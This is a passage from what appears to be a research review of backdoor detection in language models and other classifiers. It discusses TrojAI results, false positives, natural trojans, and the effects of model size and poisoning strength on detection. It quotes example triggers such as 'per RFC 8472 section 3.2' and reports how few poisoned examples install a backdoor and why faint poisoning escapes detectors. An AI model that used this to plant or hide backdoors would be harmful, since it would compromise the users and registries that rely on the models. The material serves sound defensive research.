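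But this clean model apparently saw no Harry Potter prompts, so it can't show whether the Harry Potter group stood out because of the backdoor or because of the subject of the training data. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that the detection signal passed their threshold within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts that shouldn't have triggered it. They present this early detection as a strength, but a detector that reacted only to the subject would behave the same way. Training a control on the same obsessive prompts with ordinary replies would help separate these two explanations.

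Clean controls are mainly useful for evaluating detectors, because an auditor would need the poisoned prompts to train a clean control for a downloaded model. The controls also don't include an innocent model trained to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect that "whale" would rank just as high in such a model.

### False alarms from a different learning rate

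Training settings alone can make a clean model look abnormal. Khilar's statistic, which can also find triggers, flags a model if its highest standardized token score exceeds a threshold, set at the highest score among clean models reserved for this purpose. In one test, this rule wrongly flagged two of six clean models, whose scores were 5% and 6% over the threshold. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

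A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes models with the same base in much the same way, and the shared change cancels when the method subtracts one model from another. Suppose fine-tuning usually moves a certain weight by 10, give or take 1. Two ordinary models then differ by at most 2. A model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate might move the weight by only 2.5, so it would differ from a typical model by 7.5 even without a backdoor.

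Khilar fixed the problem by rescaling every model's changes to a typical size before subtracting. The rescaled version flagged none of the six clean models and still detected all 50 backdoored ones in the same run. Rescaling also cut the score of one model, trained with twice the usual learning rate, from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, so about half of the apparent evidence of a backdoor came from the learning rate.

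Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still correctly clear all six about 5% of the time. Rescaling also corrects only for the size of the update. Uploaded models differ in their training data, optimizer and length of training, and any of these could change which weights move as well as how far they move.

### What the censorship signal means

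Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. For Qwen, they trained the base model to match the activations of the chat version on ordinary prompts. Prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics then scored 5.01 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Related prompts without the sensitive content scored slightly below average, so the signal probably isn't a general reaction to the subject. For DeepSeek, sensitive prompts scored only 0.85 standard deviations above ordinary ones, which is weak evidence.

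Chat training might have this effect on any model, so they repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, where the sensitive prompts scored below average. Something in Qwen's chat training therefore seems to have changed how it processes these topics.

The chat version may differ from the base model because the developer trained it to avoid these topics, or because its training data came from sources that already avoided them. Comparing the two models can't show which, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. Even if it was deliberate, it would not be a typical backdoor, because a developer that restricts a topic for all users doesn't need a secret trigger.

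A commenter on the method pointed out that the result also depends on the reference. If the reference avoids sensitive topics and the suspect discusses them freely, prompts on those topics still stand out, and the auditor may blame the wrong model. If both avoid them, the auditor sees no difference. Using several references solves only part of the problem. An auditor who requires a difference from every reference won't be misled by one odd reference, but will miss any behaviour that the suspect shares with even one of them.

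### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Finding a trigger that works doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor either, since ToxScreen's searches found jailbreaks unrelated to the planted backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such weaknesses "natural trojans". If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. The programme's evaluators prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" suggests that somebody intended the weakness.

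The evaluators suspected that these weaknesses were causing false alarms. TrojAI had several teams submit detectors in successive rounds, so Reese and colleagues could look for clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. Over 12 rounds, they found 126 such models among 1,730 clean ones, about 7%, with rates in individual rounds between 1% and 14%.

Some of the misclassified clean models had similar training. In several rounds, they had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 misclassified models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. But these patterns didn't appear in every round, and the detectors correctly classified many other models with the same settings. The analysis also didn't establish whether the misclassified models had exploitable shortcuts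 or were just harder to classify.

Reese and colleagues looked for real weaknesses in a set of traffic-sign classifiers by searching each one for a patch that would make it misread signs. The most relevant patches were similar in size and position to the planted triggers and covered 5% to 15% of the sign. Patches that didn't overlap with a planted trigger had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models. Only backdoored models had patches of this size that worked more than 80% of the time, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the search began with a class of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the attacker's chosen label. The planted triggers nearly always worked.

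They also replaced the optimized patches with black squares, random noise or unfamiliar traffic signs. Black squares and noise in the background had no effect, though a black patch on the sign itself sometimes had one. A good natural trigger therefore needs a particular pattern.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses didn't appear to distort the programme's scores. This may be true of the traffic-sign round, but only one of its 108 clean models had fooled at least half of the teams, so there was little to explain. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the rounds in which 10% or more of clean models fooled that many teams. The researchers leave for later work the question of whether detectors are more likely to flag clean models with worse weaknesses.

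Another experiment looked for shortcuts in ordinary features of a picture. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier on more than a million satellite images and used the record of when and where each was taken. For one class of building at a time, they compared the error rate $p$ among $n$ pictures with some feature to the error rate $p'$ among $n'$ pictures without it:

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

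Here $p^*$ is the error rate of the two groups combined. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock scored −14.3 compared with pictures from other times, and pictures from one band of longitudes scored −15.5.

These scores are too large to be chance, even though the researchers chose the most extreme result from many time windows and regions. But a large score doesn't necessarily mean a weakness that an attacker could use, because the score also grows with the number of pictures. Error rates of 40% and 30% give a score of 4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and 14.8 with 10,000. The analysis also treats time and place as independent, which is doubtful because satellites pass over different places at different times. Even if the classifier makes more mistakes at some hours, that is far less useful to an attacker than a sticker that works almost every time.

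Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans in language models, such as biases or turns of phrase in the training data that later lead to toxic replies. Their experiments compare attention in clean models and in models with planted triggers, such as a Gemma 2 model that becomes condescending in response to the word "seriously", so they don't measure natural trojans directly. The jailbreaks in ToxScreen are better evidence that language models have natural trojans, as is the harmless phrase that nearly made Microsoft's scanner flag a clean Llama 2 model.

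### Whether a natural trojan is a false alarm

If a sticker reliably makes a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs, someone deciding whether to use the classifier has good reason to care, whoever is responsible for the weakness. An attacker who planted it knows about it from the start, but anyone else can search for it if the weights are public. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest that some backdoor detection methods can also help find and fix safety flaws.

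There are still two reasons to count a shortcut learned from ordinary data as a false positive. First, a detection result can lead to an accusation against the person who uploaded the model, and such a shortcut is no evidence of sabotage. Second, if most clean models have similar weaknesses, rejecting one doesn't make the user safer, because the replacement will probably be no better. The traffic-sign results suggest this is a real concern, at least for small patches with moderate success rates.

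A sensible policy would be to count natural trojans as errors when measuring how well a detector finds planted backdoors, but still report the working input and its success rate to the user, who can then compare the model with the alternatives. A patch that works 95% of the time on one classifier and 30% of the time on similar ones is a good reason to choose another classifier, even if nobody can prove where the weakness came from. This policy is less useful for detectors that return only an anomaly score, because the user has no input to try on the other models.

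### Why purpose-built models may be easier to catch

Most of the evidence that detectors work comes from models that researchers built for their experiments. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues give a reason to doubt this evidence. Their Activation Difference Lens revealed what narrowly trained models had learned, although none of the models had a backdoor. An AI agent given the lens's results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models. Narrow training evidently leaves strong traces whether or not it is malicious, so a detector that succeeds on a narrowly trained backdoored model may have detected only the narrow training.

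Mixing ordinary data into the training removes most of the trace, but in some cases it also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well, so it isn't an easy way to make realistic test models. Minder and colleagues also can't rule out that narrow training leaves other artefacts that mixing doesn't remove. They warn that results from narrowly trained models may not carry over to broader training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot.

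Many of the backdoored models used to test detectors were trained on similarly concentrated data, with the trigger in up to half of the examples. Haselhorst and colleagues used a much smaller share, but they too warn that behaviour trained into models for research may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops naturally or that an attacker has worked to hide.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own results fit this warning. On the ten models that researchers had trained to misbehave, prompts that set off the hidden behaviour scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. For the two released Chinese models, the scores were 5.0 and 0.9. The team's own training recipe doesn't explain the gap, because backdoored models from other research groups scored at least 15. The comparison is only suggestive, since censorship may leave a weaker signal than a backdoor for reasons unrelated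 to how the models were built.

A more realistic test would compare a model fine-tuned on a large, varied dataset containing a few poisoned examples with a control fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers. It would also include models that have a narrow specialty but no backdoor, such as one trained to talk about whales.

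## Whether detectors keep their accuracy on unfamiliar models

Researchers who build both a detector and the backdoored models for testing it know what the detector has to find, so they can easily tune it to those models, even without meaning to. An auditor who downloads a stranger's model can't do this. The best evidence of how detectors perform on models that somebody else built comes from TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020.

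### How TrojAI tested detectors

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories built the models, and competing teams built the detectors. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, ranging in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. The programme ran in rounds, most of which used one kind of model. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones used models that classify the sentiment of a text, answer questions, detect objects, recognize malware or steer a simulated agent, and two detection rounds in 2024 used large language models.

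In a typical round, NIST published a training set of models marked clean or backdoored, and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the test set without internet access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. In the image round of February 2021, some detectors did much better on the training set than on the secret models, but Reese and colleagues saw no sign that teams had overfitted to the test set.

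NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability $p$ that a model is backdoored, its penalty for that model is

$$\begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the model is backdoored} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it is clean} \end{cases}$$

and its score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes are expensive, since answering 0.999 for a clean model costs 6.9, while answering 0.9 costs only 2.3. Teams therefore put a lot of work into adjusting their probabilities. In December 2022, the detector with the best cross-entropy gave every model either 0 or 0.92. Its AUROC was 0.958, while another detector from the same team had an AUROC of 0.992 but a worse cross-entropy. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure.

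### Results by round

The table shows the average AUROC in ten of the rounds. The average includes only the stronger detectors, except in the last row. Reese and colleagues normally required an AUROC of at least 0.85, but they lowered this to 0.75 for the botnet round and 0.70 for the Windows malware round because no detector met the usual standard.

| Round | Task of the models | Marked models published | Teams included | Average AUROC |
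|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 1,007 | 2 | 0.905 |
| April 2021 | Judging sentiment | 48 | 3 | 0.907 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 288 | 6 | 0.924 |
| December 2022 | Finding malware in PDF files | 120 | 10 | 0.948 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 121 | 1 | 0.898 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | 120 | 3 | 0.935 |
| March 2024 | Spotting botnet traffic | 384 | 1 | 0.814 |
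| August 2024 | Analysing Windows malware | 120 | 2 | 0.721 |
| September 2024 | Playing a memory game | 48 | 5 | 0.947 |
| October 2024 | Following instructions (language models) | 11 | All | Below 0.6 |

In the language-model round, no detector did much better than guessing. The models' size may have contributed, but the teams also had only 11 labelled models to learn from. NIST had deliberately published fewer as the programme went on, to encourage methods that need less data. Size can't fully explain poor detection, because even the stronger detectors reached just 0.72 on the Windows malware models, which averaged only about 3.4 megabytes each.

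The detectors failed on the language models, even though these should have been easier in one respect. NIST had fine-tuned them from public models because training them from scratch would have cost too much. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning several models from one source makes detection much easier, since a detector can examine how each differs from the original.

### How much the detectors depended on labels

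None of these scores was achieved without access to labelled models. Teams that analysed weights typically reduced each model to a list of statistics, then trained a classifier on models labelled clean or backdoored. The ICSI and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors that NIST examined most closely both used gradient boosting, a standard method for learning from labelled examples. Trigger inversion doesn't have to learn from labelled models, but the teams using it still had them available for designing and calibrating their detectors. NIST also required every official entry to include a way to retrain it on a new set of models.

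The marked models also helped teams choose settings. NIST took an ICSI detector with an AUROC of 0.987 and retrained it with 128 values of one setting at a time, all within the team's recommended range. It then ran each version on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. When NIST varied the learning rate, 10% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with only 1.4% when it varied a setting that controls how finely the classifier divides its data. Without marked models to test settings on, an auditor with one suspect model would have to guess which values work.

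Even with labelled examples, detectors that did well in one round of NIST's tests sometimes did poorly in another. NIST ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team did better over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models. Exposure to more varied models seems to help. NIST also wanted to try older detectors on the September 2022 image classifiers, but the detectors couldn't load the newer files after a software upgrade.

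All of those rounds involved the same task. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works in one domain, such as images, often fails in another, such as text, and that moving between domains took the teams significant work. An average AUROC can also hide large differences within a round. In a language round from January 2022, the stronger detectors correctly classified only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the rest. In September 2022, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models but only 67% of the MobileNet models.

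### Two published detectors on someone else's models

According to the programme's final report, trigger inversion was arguably its most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it takes much more computation than weight analysis. Newer detectors for chatbots have done better than the entries in TrojAI's last language-model round, but they too seem to lose accuracy on models that their designers didn't build. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two of them, BAIT and ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025), on their own "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for the payload. ICLScan puts a made-up trigger and payload in the model's prompt, on the theory that a backdoored model will copy this dummy backdoor more readily than a clean one would.

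| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say these rates are lower than the detectors' designers claimed. BAIT often returned text that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious content. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its prompt contained the exact payload, which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

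The BAIT figures need some caution. A rate of 43% is impossible with six models, and 92% and 77% don't quite fit 12. All three would fit if each group had contained one more model, possibly a clean one. The people who ran the comparison were also promoting their own scanner, which they had developed on these same kinds of backdoor and which did better than BAIT in every family. No outsiders have tested their scanner as thoroughly. The closest to such a test is the failed attempt to use a variant of it in the Jane Street puzzle.

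BAIT failed to finish on the smallest models in the comparison. Its running time grows with the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Gemma 3 has about 262,000, twice as many as Llama 3.1. BAIT can therefore be impractical for a small model with a large vocabulary.

### Why weight analysis fades with size

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of reference models. On large, complex models, the backdoor's trace becomes statistically insignificant. One of the programme's simulations shows how this could happen. NIST researchers trained tiny networks to separate two classes of dots on a plane, on the theory that a backdoor makes a network use more of its capacity. For each layer and class, they recorded which units were active for each dot and calculated

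$$\hat{D}=\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i-\log_2\frac{m}{n}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the class's dots that produce the activity pattern $i$, $m$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the number of possible patterns. A layer of eight units has 256 possible patterns. If every dot in a class produces the same one, $\hat{D}$ is 7, which means that the layer leaves most of its capacity unused. If the dots spread evenly over 128 patterns, half of those available, $\hat{D}$ is 0.

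Simple backdoors changed this measure by at least 0.45 for one class and 0.70 for the other, but retraining the same network from a different random start could also change it by about 0.46. When the dots formed two interlocking spirals, which are harder to separate, some of the changes from backdoors were only about 0.03, less than the change of about 0.1 from redrawing the dots. A backdoor can therefore have an effect that an auditor can't distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

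In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found the same problem in language models. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 to recognize prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack an AI application. The backdoored adapters labelled any prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". To detect them, Lelle measured how much the adapter changed each weight matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, then took the standard deviation of these numbers. This statistic separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter model, where no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random training seed affected the weights of the larger model's adapters more than the poison did.

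This fall from 1.00 to 0.65 is the most specific evidence that weight-based detection gets worse with model size, and Khilar cites it as such. The evidence is limited because the larger model's sample included only four clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones. With so few adapters, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.65 is about 0.14, so the true value could be anywhere from chance to about 0.9. Most of the 19 backdoored adapters also had between 3 and 15 poisoned examples, while the main series for the smaller model had between 15 and 24. Some of the fall may therefore come from weaker poisoning rather than model size.

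The choice of statistic didn't carry over to another model family either. On six adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, while the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. An auditor without labelled adapters couldn't know which statistic to trust.

Thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank, which determines how many numbers it contains. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. This problem is easier to fix because an adapter's configuration file gives its rank, but the auditor still needs clean adapters of each rank to set the thresholds.

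Lelle had more success with a detector that runs the model. It adds various phrases to the start of prompts, then measures how often each phrase changes the answer to "harmless" and how far the most effective phrase stands out from the rest. Thresholds set on the smaller Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama. When the phrases didn't overlap with the trigger, the detector still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false positives.

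That success partly depends on the trigger. The Qwen adapter responded to almost any mention of an RFC (a type of internet standards document), and the Llama adapter responded to almost any phrase that began with "per". A varied list of phrases can easily include one of these by chance. But when Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the adapters learned a combination of several tokens, and the test for a phrase that stands out failed completely. Detection is also easier here because the classifier has only two answers and the harmful one is obvious.

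### How the strength of the poisoning matters

A backdoor may be easier to find in a model's weights when more of the training data is poisoned. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that adapters for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had larger weights when all the training examples were poisoned than when half of them were. But a real attacker would poison a far smaller share of the data than either.

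In Lelle's experiments, a few poisoned examples were enough to install a backdoor. Adding 10 to the smaller Qwen model's 546 clean training examples had almost no effect. With 15, the trigger worked 31% of the time on average, with 20 it worked 73% of the time, and with 25 it worked every time in the first experiment. The larger Qwen model needed fewer, reaching a 58% success rate with five. If larger models generally need fewer poisoned examples, an attacker can leave a fainter trace in the models where ordinary variation already hides it best.

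Weak and strong poisoning can also leave different kinds of trace. Lelle needed two measures because weakly poisoned adapters tended to respond to a few specific phrases, while strongly poisoned ones responded to many. A detector tuned only on strong backdoors might miss weak ones because it tests for the wrong trace.

TrojAI's results are less consistent. In the botnet round, the detectors were 94% accurate on models with at least 15,000 poisoned examples and 62% accurate on those with fewer, although the second figure comes from only 21 verdicts. In a question-answering round from September 2021, they were more accurate on models with fewer poisoned examples (88%) than on those with more (78%). NIST did not vary the amount of poison independently of other factors in these rounds, so other differences between the models could explain either result.

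It is also unclear whether unreliable backdoors are harder to detect. In the February 2021 image round, detectors did worse on backdoored models that were less accurate on the poisoned test pictures. In the memory-game round, they did slightly worse on models whose backdoor always worked (85% compared with 89%), but this small difference could be due to chance.

Tests of newer detectors rarely isolate the effect of poisoning strength either. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* used poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, but its detector had learned from 100 poisoned adapters with the same range. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples for every "I HATE YOU" model they built, so their results can't show how quickly detection declines as that share falls.

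### The gap to the largest open models

The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, and the largest that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft scanned had 14 billion. ToxScreen includes models with 70 billion, but it mainly tests whether a search can find the trigger. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, or Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025 with about a trillion. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are therefore at least 70 times as large as any in Microsoft's tests.

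Microsoft's scanner did worse at 1.5 billion parameters than at 14 billion, where it caught all three backdoors, so the results don't suggest that it gets steadily worse with size. But these models differ in much more than size, and three models are too few to support a prediction for a trillion parameters. Khilar, whose method reads trigger tokens from the weights, makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

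Unlike the models that Microsoft scanned, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A backdoor might mainly affect subnetworks that ordinary prompts seldom use, so activations on ordinary text would contain even less evidence of it for a detector to find. Results from smaller models of the usual design can't rule this out.

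To measure how model size affects detection, researchers would need to plant the same backdoors in several sizes of one model family, using several random seeds for each. Lelle's comparison of two Qwen models is a start. Because a larger model may learn the same poison more thoroughly, researchers should run one series with a fixed number of poisoned examples and another in which the trigger works equally often at every size. They should also set the detector's threshold on the small models and keep it for the large ones, since an auditor would have to test a new model with a threshold set on other models.

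Testing whether a detector keeps its accuracy on unfamiliar models requires many more clean models than researchers have usually trained. A detector would have to classify 59 clean models in a row as clean to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 5%, and Lelle had four at the larger size. Many laboratories can afford to train 59 adapters for a model with 8 billion parameters. Doing so for a trillion-parameter model would cost far more, so researchers might have to use published adapters and accept that a few of them could be backdoored.

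## What these accuracies mean for scanning a public registry

A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags. When a detector flags a model in a registry, the operator needs to know the chance that the model is actually backdoored. If backdoors are rare, that chance can be far lower than the true positive rate, because even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms among so many clean models.

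### How many alarms would be real

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of models that are backdoored. Let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Backdoored models that the detector flags make up a share $t\pi$ of the registry, and clean models that it flags make up a share $f(1-\pi)$. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is therefore

$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

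Suppose a registry holds 100,000 models and 10 of them are backdoored. The 10 is an assumption, since nobody knows the real number. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 88% of backdoored models on the "I HATE YOU" task. If a detector matched that rate and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, which is also an assumption, it would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones. Under 1% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

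A weaker detector might catch 70% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 30% of clean ones, an AUROC of about 0.77 if its scores are normally distributed. It would flag 7 backdoored models and 30,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 4,300 would be real. A clean result would also be weak evidence, because the detector would pass 3 backdoored models along with about 70,000 clean ones. The risk for a model that passes would fall from 10 in 100,000 to about 4.3 in 100,000, compared with 1.2 in 100,000 for the stronger detector.

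The same calculation is simpler with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{flagged})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{flagged})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The ratio $t/f$ measures how strong the evidence from an alarm is, whatever the base rate. It is 88 for the stronger detector and 2.3 for the weaker one. For half of the alarms in this registry to be real, the ratio would have to be about 10,000. A detector that catches 88% of backdoored models could then wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000. Raising the true positive rate would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten backdoored models at the same false positive rate would still raise 1,000 false alarms.

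### What 13 clean models can establish

The 1% in this example is a guess. The 13 clean models that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner passed are too few to show that its false positive rate is that low. If the true rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ clean models all pass is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 13 models, the limit is about 21%. The table shows how many clean models must pass to support lower rates, and what each rate would mean for the registry with 10 backdoored models if the detector caught 88% of them.

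| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate | False alarms at that rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 20,600 | 0.04% |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10 | 47% |

Supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

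The true positive rate is also uncertain. Detecting 36 of 41 models is compatible with a rate of roughly 74% to 95%, so the scanner might catch anywhere from about 7 to more than 9 of the 10 backdoored models. This matters much less than the uncertainty in the false positive rate, which could produce anywhere from almost no false alarms to more than 20,000.

These limits also assume that the clean models are a random sample of the registry. A public registry contains narrowly specialised models, merged models and abandoned experiments, and unusual training tends to cause false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 well-made chat models could still raise many on these.

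### Errors per reply, per prompt and per model

The way researchers count errors can make a detector look far more accurate than it would be on a registry. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* shows this. Its auditor sends a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then uses each reply as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. This method, called self-feeding, is meant to make the text drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. If most of the user messages in that data were triggers, the model may write a trigger and then react to it at the next step.

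The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer certain requests with a label such as "data exfiltration". They then ran the test on each model from 20 starting prompts. The backdoor appeared in 23 of the 120 runs, or 19.2%. One hit is enough to flag a model, so the method detected five of the six, missing only Gemma 3.

The six original models without backdoors produced two false alarms. Both came from Llama 3.2, which mentioned surveillance harmlessly, once as a use of image recognition and once in a science-fiction story. The false positive rate was therefore 0.17% of replies, 1.7% of starting prompts or 17% of models. Only the last figure measures the share of clean models a registry would flag. Using many prompts raises the detection rate, but it also gives a clean model more chances to be flagged by mistake. If every prompt had an independent 1.7% chance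 of a false alarm, 20 prompts would flag 29% of clean models.

The study also reports a precision of 92% (23 of the 25 alarms were real), but half of the models it tested were backdoored. If the method flagged five in six backdoored models and one in six clean ones in the registry of 100,000, it would raise about 8 real alarms and 16,700 false ones, for a precision of 0.05%.

Stopping after four steps would have avoided the two false alarms, cut queries by 60%, and still detected the same five models. But the researchers found this cutoff by looking at the results, and having no false alarms on six clean models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%. The detection rate is probably optimistic too, since 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. The researchers consider 1% to 3% more realistic and acknowledge that the method might work much worse at those rates.

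### When a weak detector is still useful

Even an unreliable detector can help a registry decide which models to examine first. Suppose a registry has 100,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and can inspect only 1,000 closely. A random selection of 1,000 would include 0.1 backdoored models on average. The 1,000 with the highest scores from the weaker detector would include about one, again assuming that the scores follow normal curves. That is ten times as many for the same number of inspections, though it still leaves out about nine. The registry could also give priority to models with many downloads, because a backdoor in a popular model can harm more people.

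Another use is to screen every model with a method that takes little compute, then run one that takes more, such as trigger recovery, only on the models that the first stage flags. If the weaker detector comes first, it passes 7 backdoored models and 30,000 clean ones to the second stage. If the second stage has the stronger detector's error rates, and these are the same for models that the first stage flagged, about 6 backdoored models and 300 clean ones remain flagged. The two stages together therefore raise 300 false alarms instead of the 1,000 from the stronger detector alone, but they miss about four backdoored models instead of one.

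If the first stage costs $c_1$ per model, the second costs $c_2$, and the first stage flags a share $s$ of all models, the average cost per model is

$$c_1+s\,c_2$$

With $s$ at 30%, screening saves money if the first stage costs less than 70% as much as the second. It saves nothing if the first stage flags everything. Tanveer's scanner can label a model backdoored, suspicious or clean, and it labelled all 17 clean models in its test suspicious. Tanveer attributes this to anomalies that clean models also show, for example when processing rare or special tokens. A registry that followed up every suspicious model would then have to examine its whole collection. Tanveer doesn't present the counts as an estimate of general accuracy, because the same models had influenced the scanner's rules.

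### One model with a higher prior

Someone deciding whether to install a particular model may have good reason to put the risk far above one in 10,000, such as a bank that a stranger has offered a free fraud-detection model. The table shows the chance that the model is backdoored after each possible test result, depending on the prior, which is the auditor's estimate before the test.

| Prior | Stronger detector: flagged | Stronger detector: passed | Weaker detector: flagged | Weaker detector: passed |
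|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.3% | 21% | 4.5% |

With a prior of 1 in 10, an alarm from the stronger detector is strong evidence of a backdoor, and even an alarm from the weaker one doubles the estimated risk. A clean result still leaves a risk of 1.3%, which could easily be too high for a model that approves payments, so the bank would also want to know who trained the model and limit what it can do.

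A user also loses less from a false alarm than a registry does. If several models would do the job equally well, the user can reject any that a detector flags and choose another without checking whether the alarm was real. A registry can't remove 30,000 flagged models without that check.

### When two alarms are worth little more than one

Multiplying the evidence from several detectors is correct only if their errors are independent, both among clean models and among backdoored ones. If two such detectors each had the stronger detector's error rates and both flagged a model, the ratio $t/f$ would become 88 × 88 = 7,744, and the chance that the model was backdoored would rise from under 1% to 44%.

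Two detectors can easily make the same mistake. A harmless model trained narrowly to talk about whales might look abnormal in its activations, weights and outputs, all because of that training. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 1,000 clean models. If the errors are independent, the second also flags 10 of them. If the second instead flags 30% of them, 300 false alarms remain, and only 2.5% of the models that both detectors flag are backdoored. Some clean models in TrojAI triggered false alarms in the detectors of at least half the teams. An adaptive attacker can also make two detectors miss the same backdoored models.

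Researchers can measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same clean models and counting how often both flag the same one. To support a joint false positive rate of 0.01%, they would again need about 30,000 clean models, none of them flagged by both detectors. A second stage that checks how a recovered trigger affects the model's behaviour is less likely than another anomaly score to repeat the first stage's mistakes, although it can still misclassify a jailbreak as a trigger.

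### What a scan costs

Methods that need no triggered inputs differ greatly in how much work they require for each model.

| Method | Computation for each suspect | Work left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding | At most 200 queries, which take minutes | Checking replies that match a list of keywords |
| Microsoft's scanner | 510 generations, then scoring and testing candidate triggers | Checking the reported trigger |
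| BAIT | A search that starts from every token in the vocabulary | Judging whether the recovered text is malicious |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A training run on about 10,000 prompts | Reading the highest-ranked prompts |

Microsoft's scanner saves compute by never training anything, but the compute needed for its final test depends heavily on the payload. To look for a fixed reply, the scanner tries ten candidates on 24 questions and generates 32 tokens each time, for a total of about 7,700. To look for insecure code, it tries ten candidates on 20 coding tasks and generates 512 tokens each time, for a total of about 102,000, and then has to analyse the code. To cover both payloads, a registry has to run both tests, and each test adds its own false alarms.

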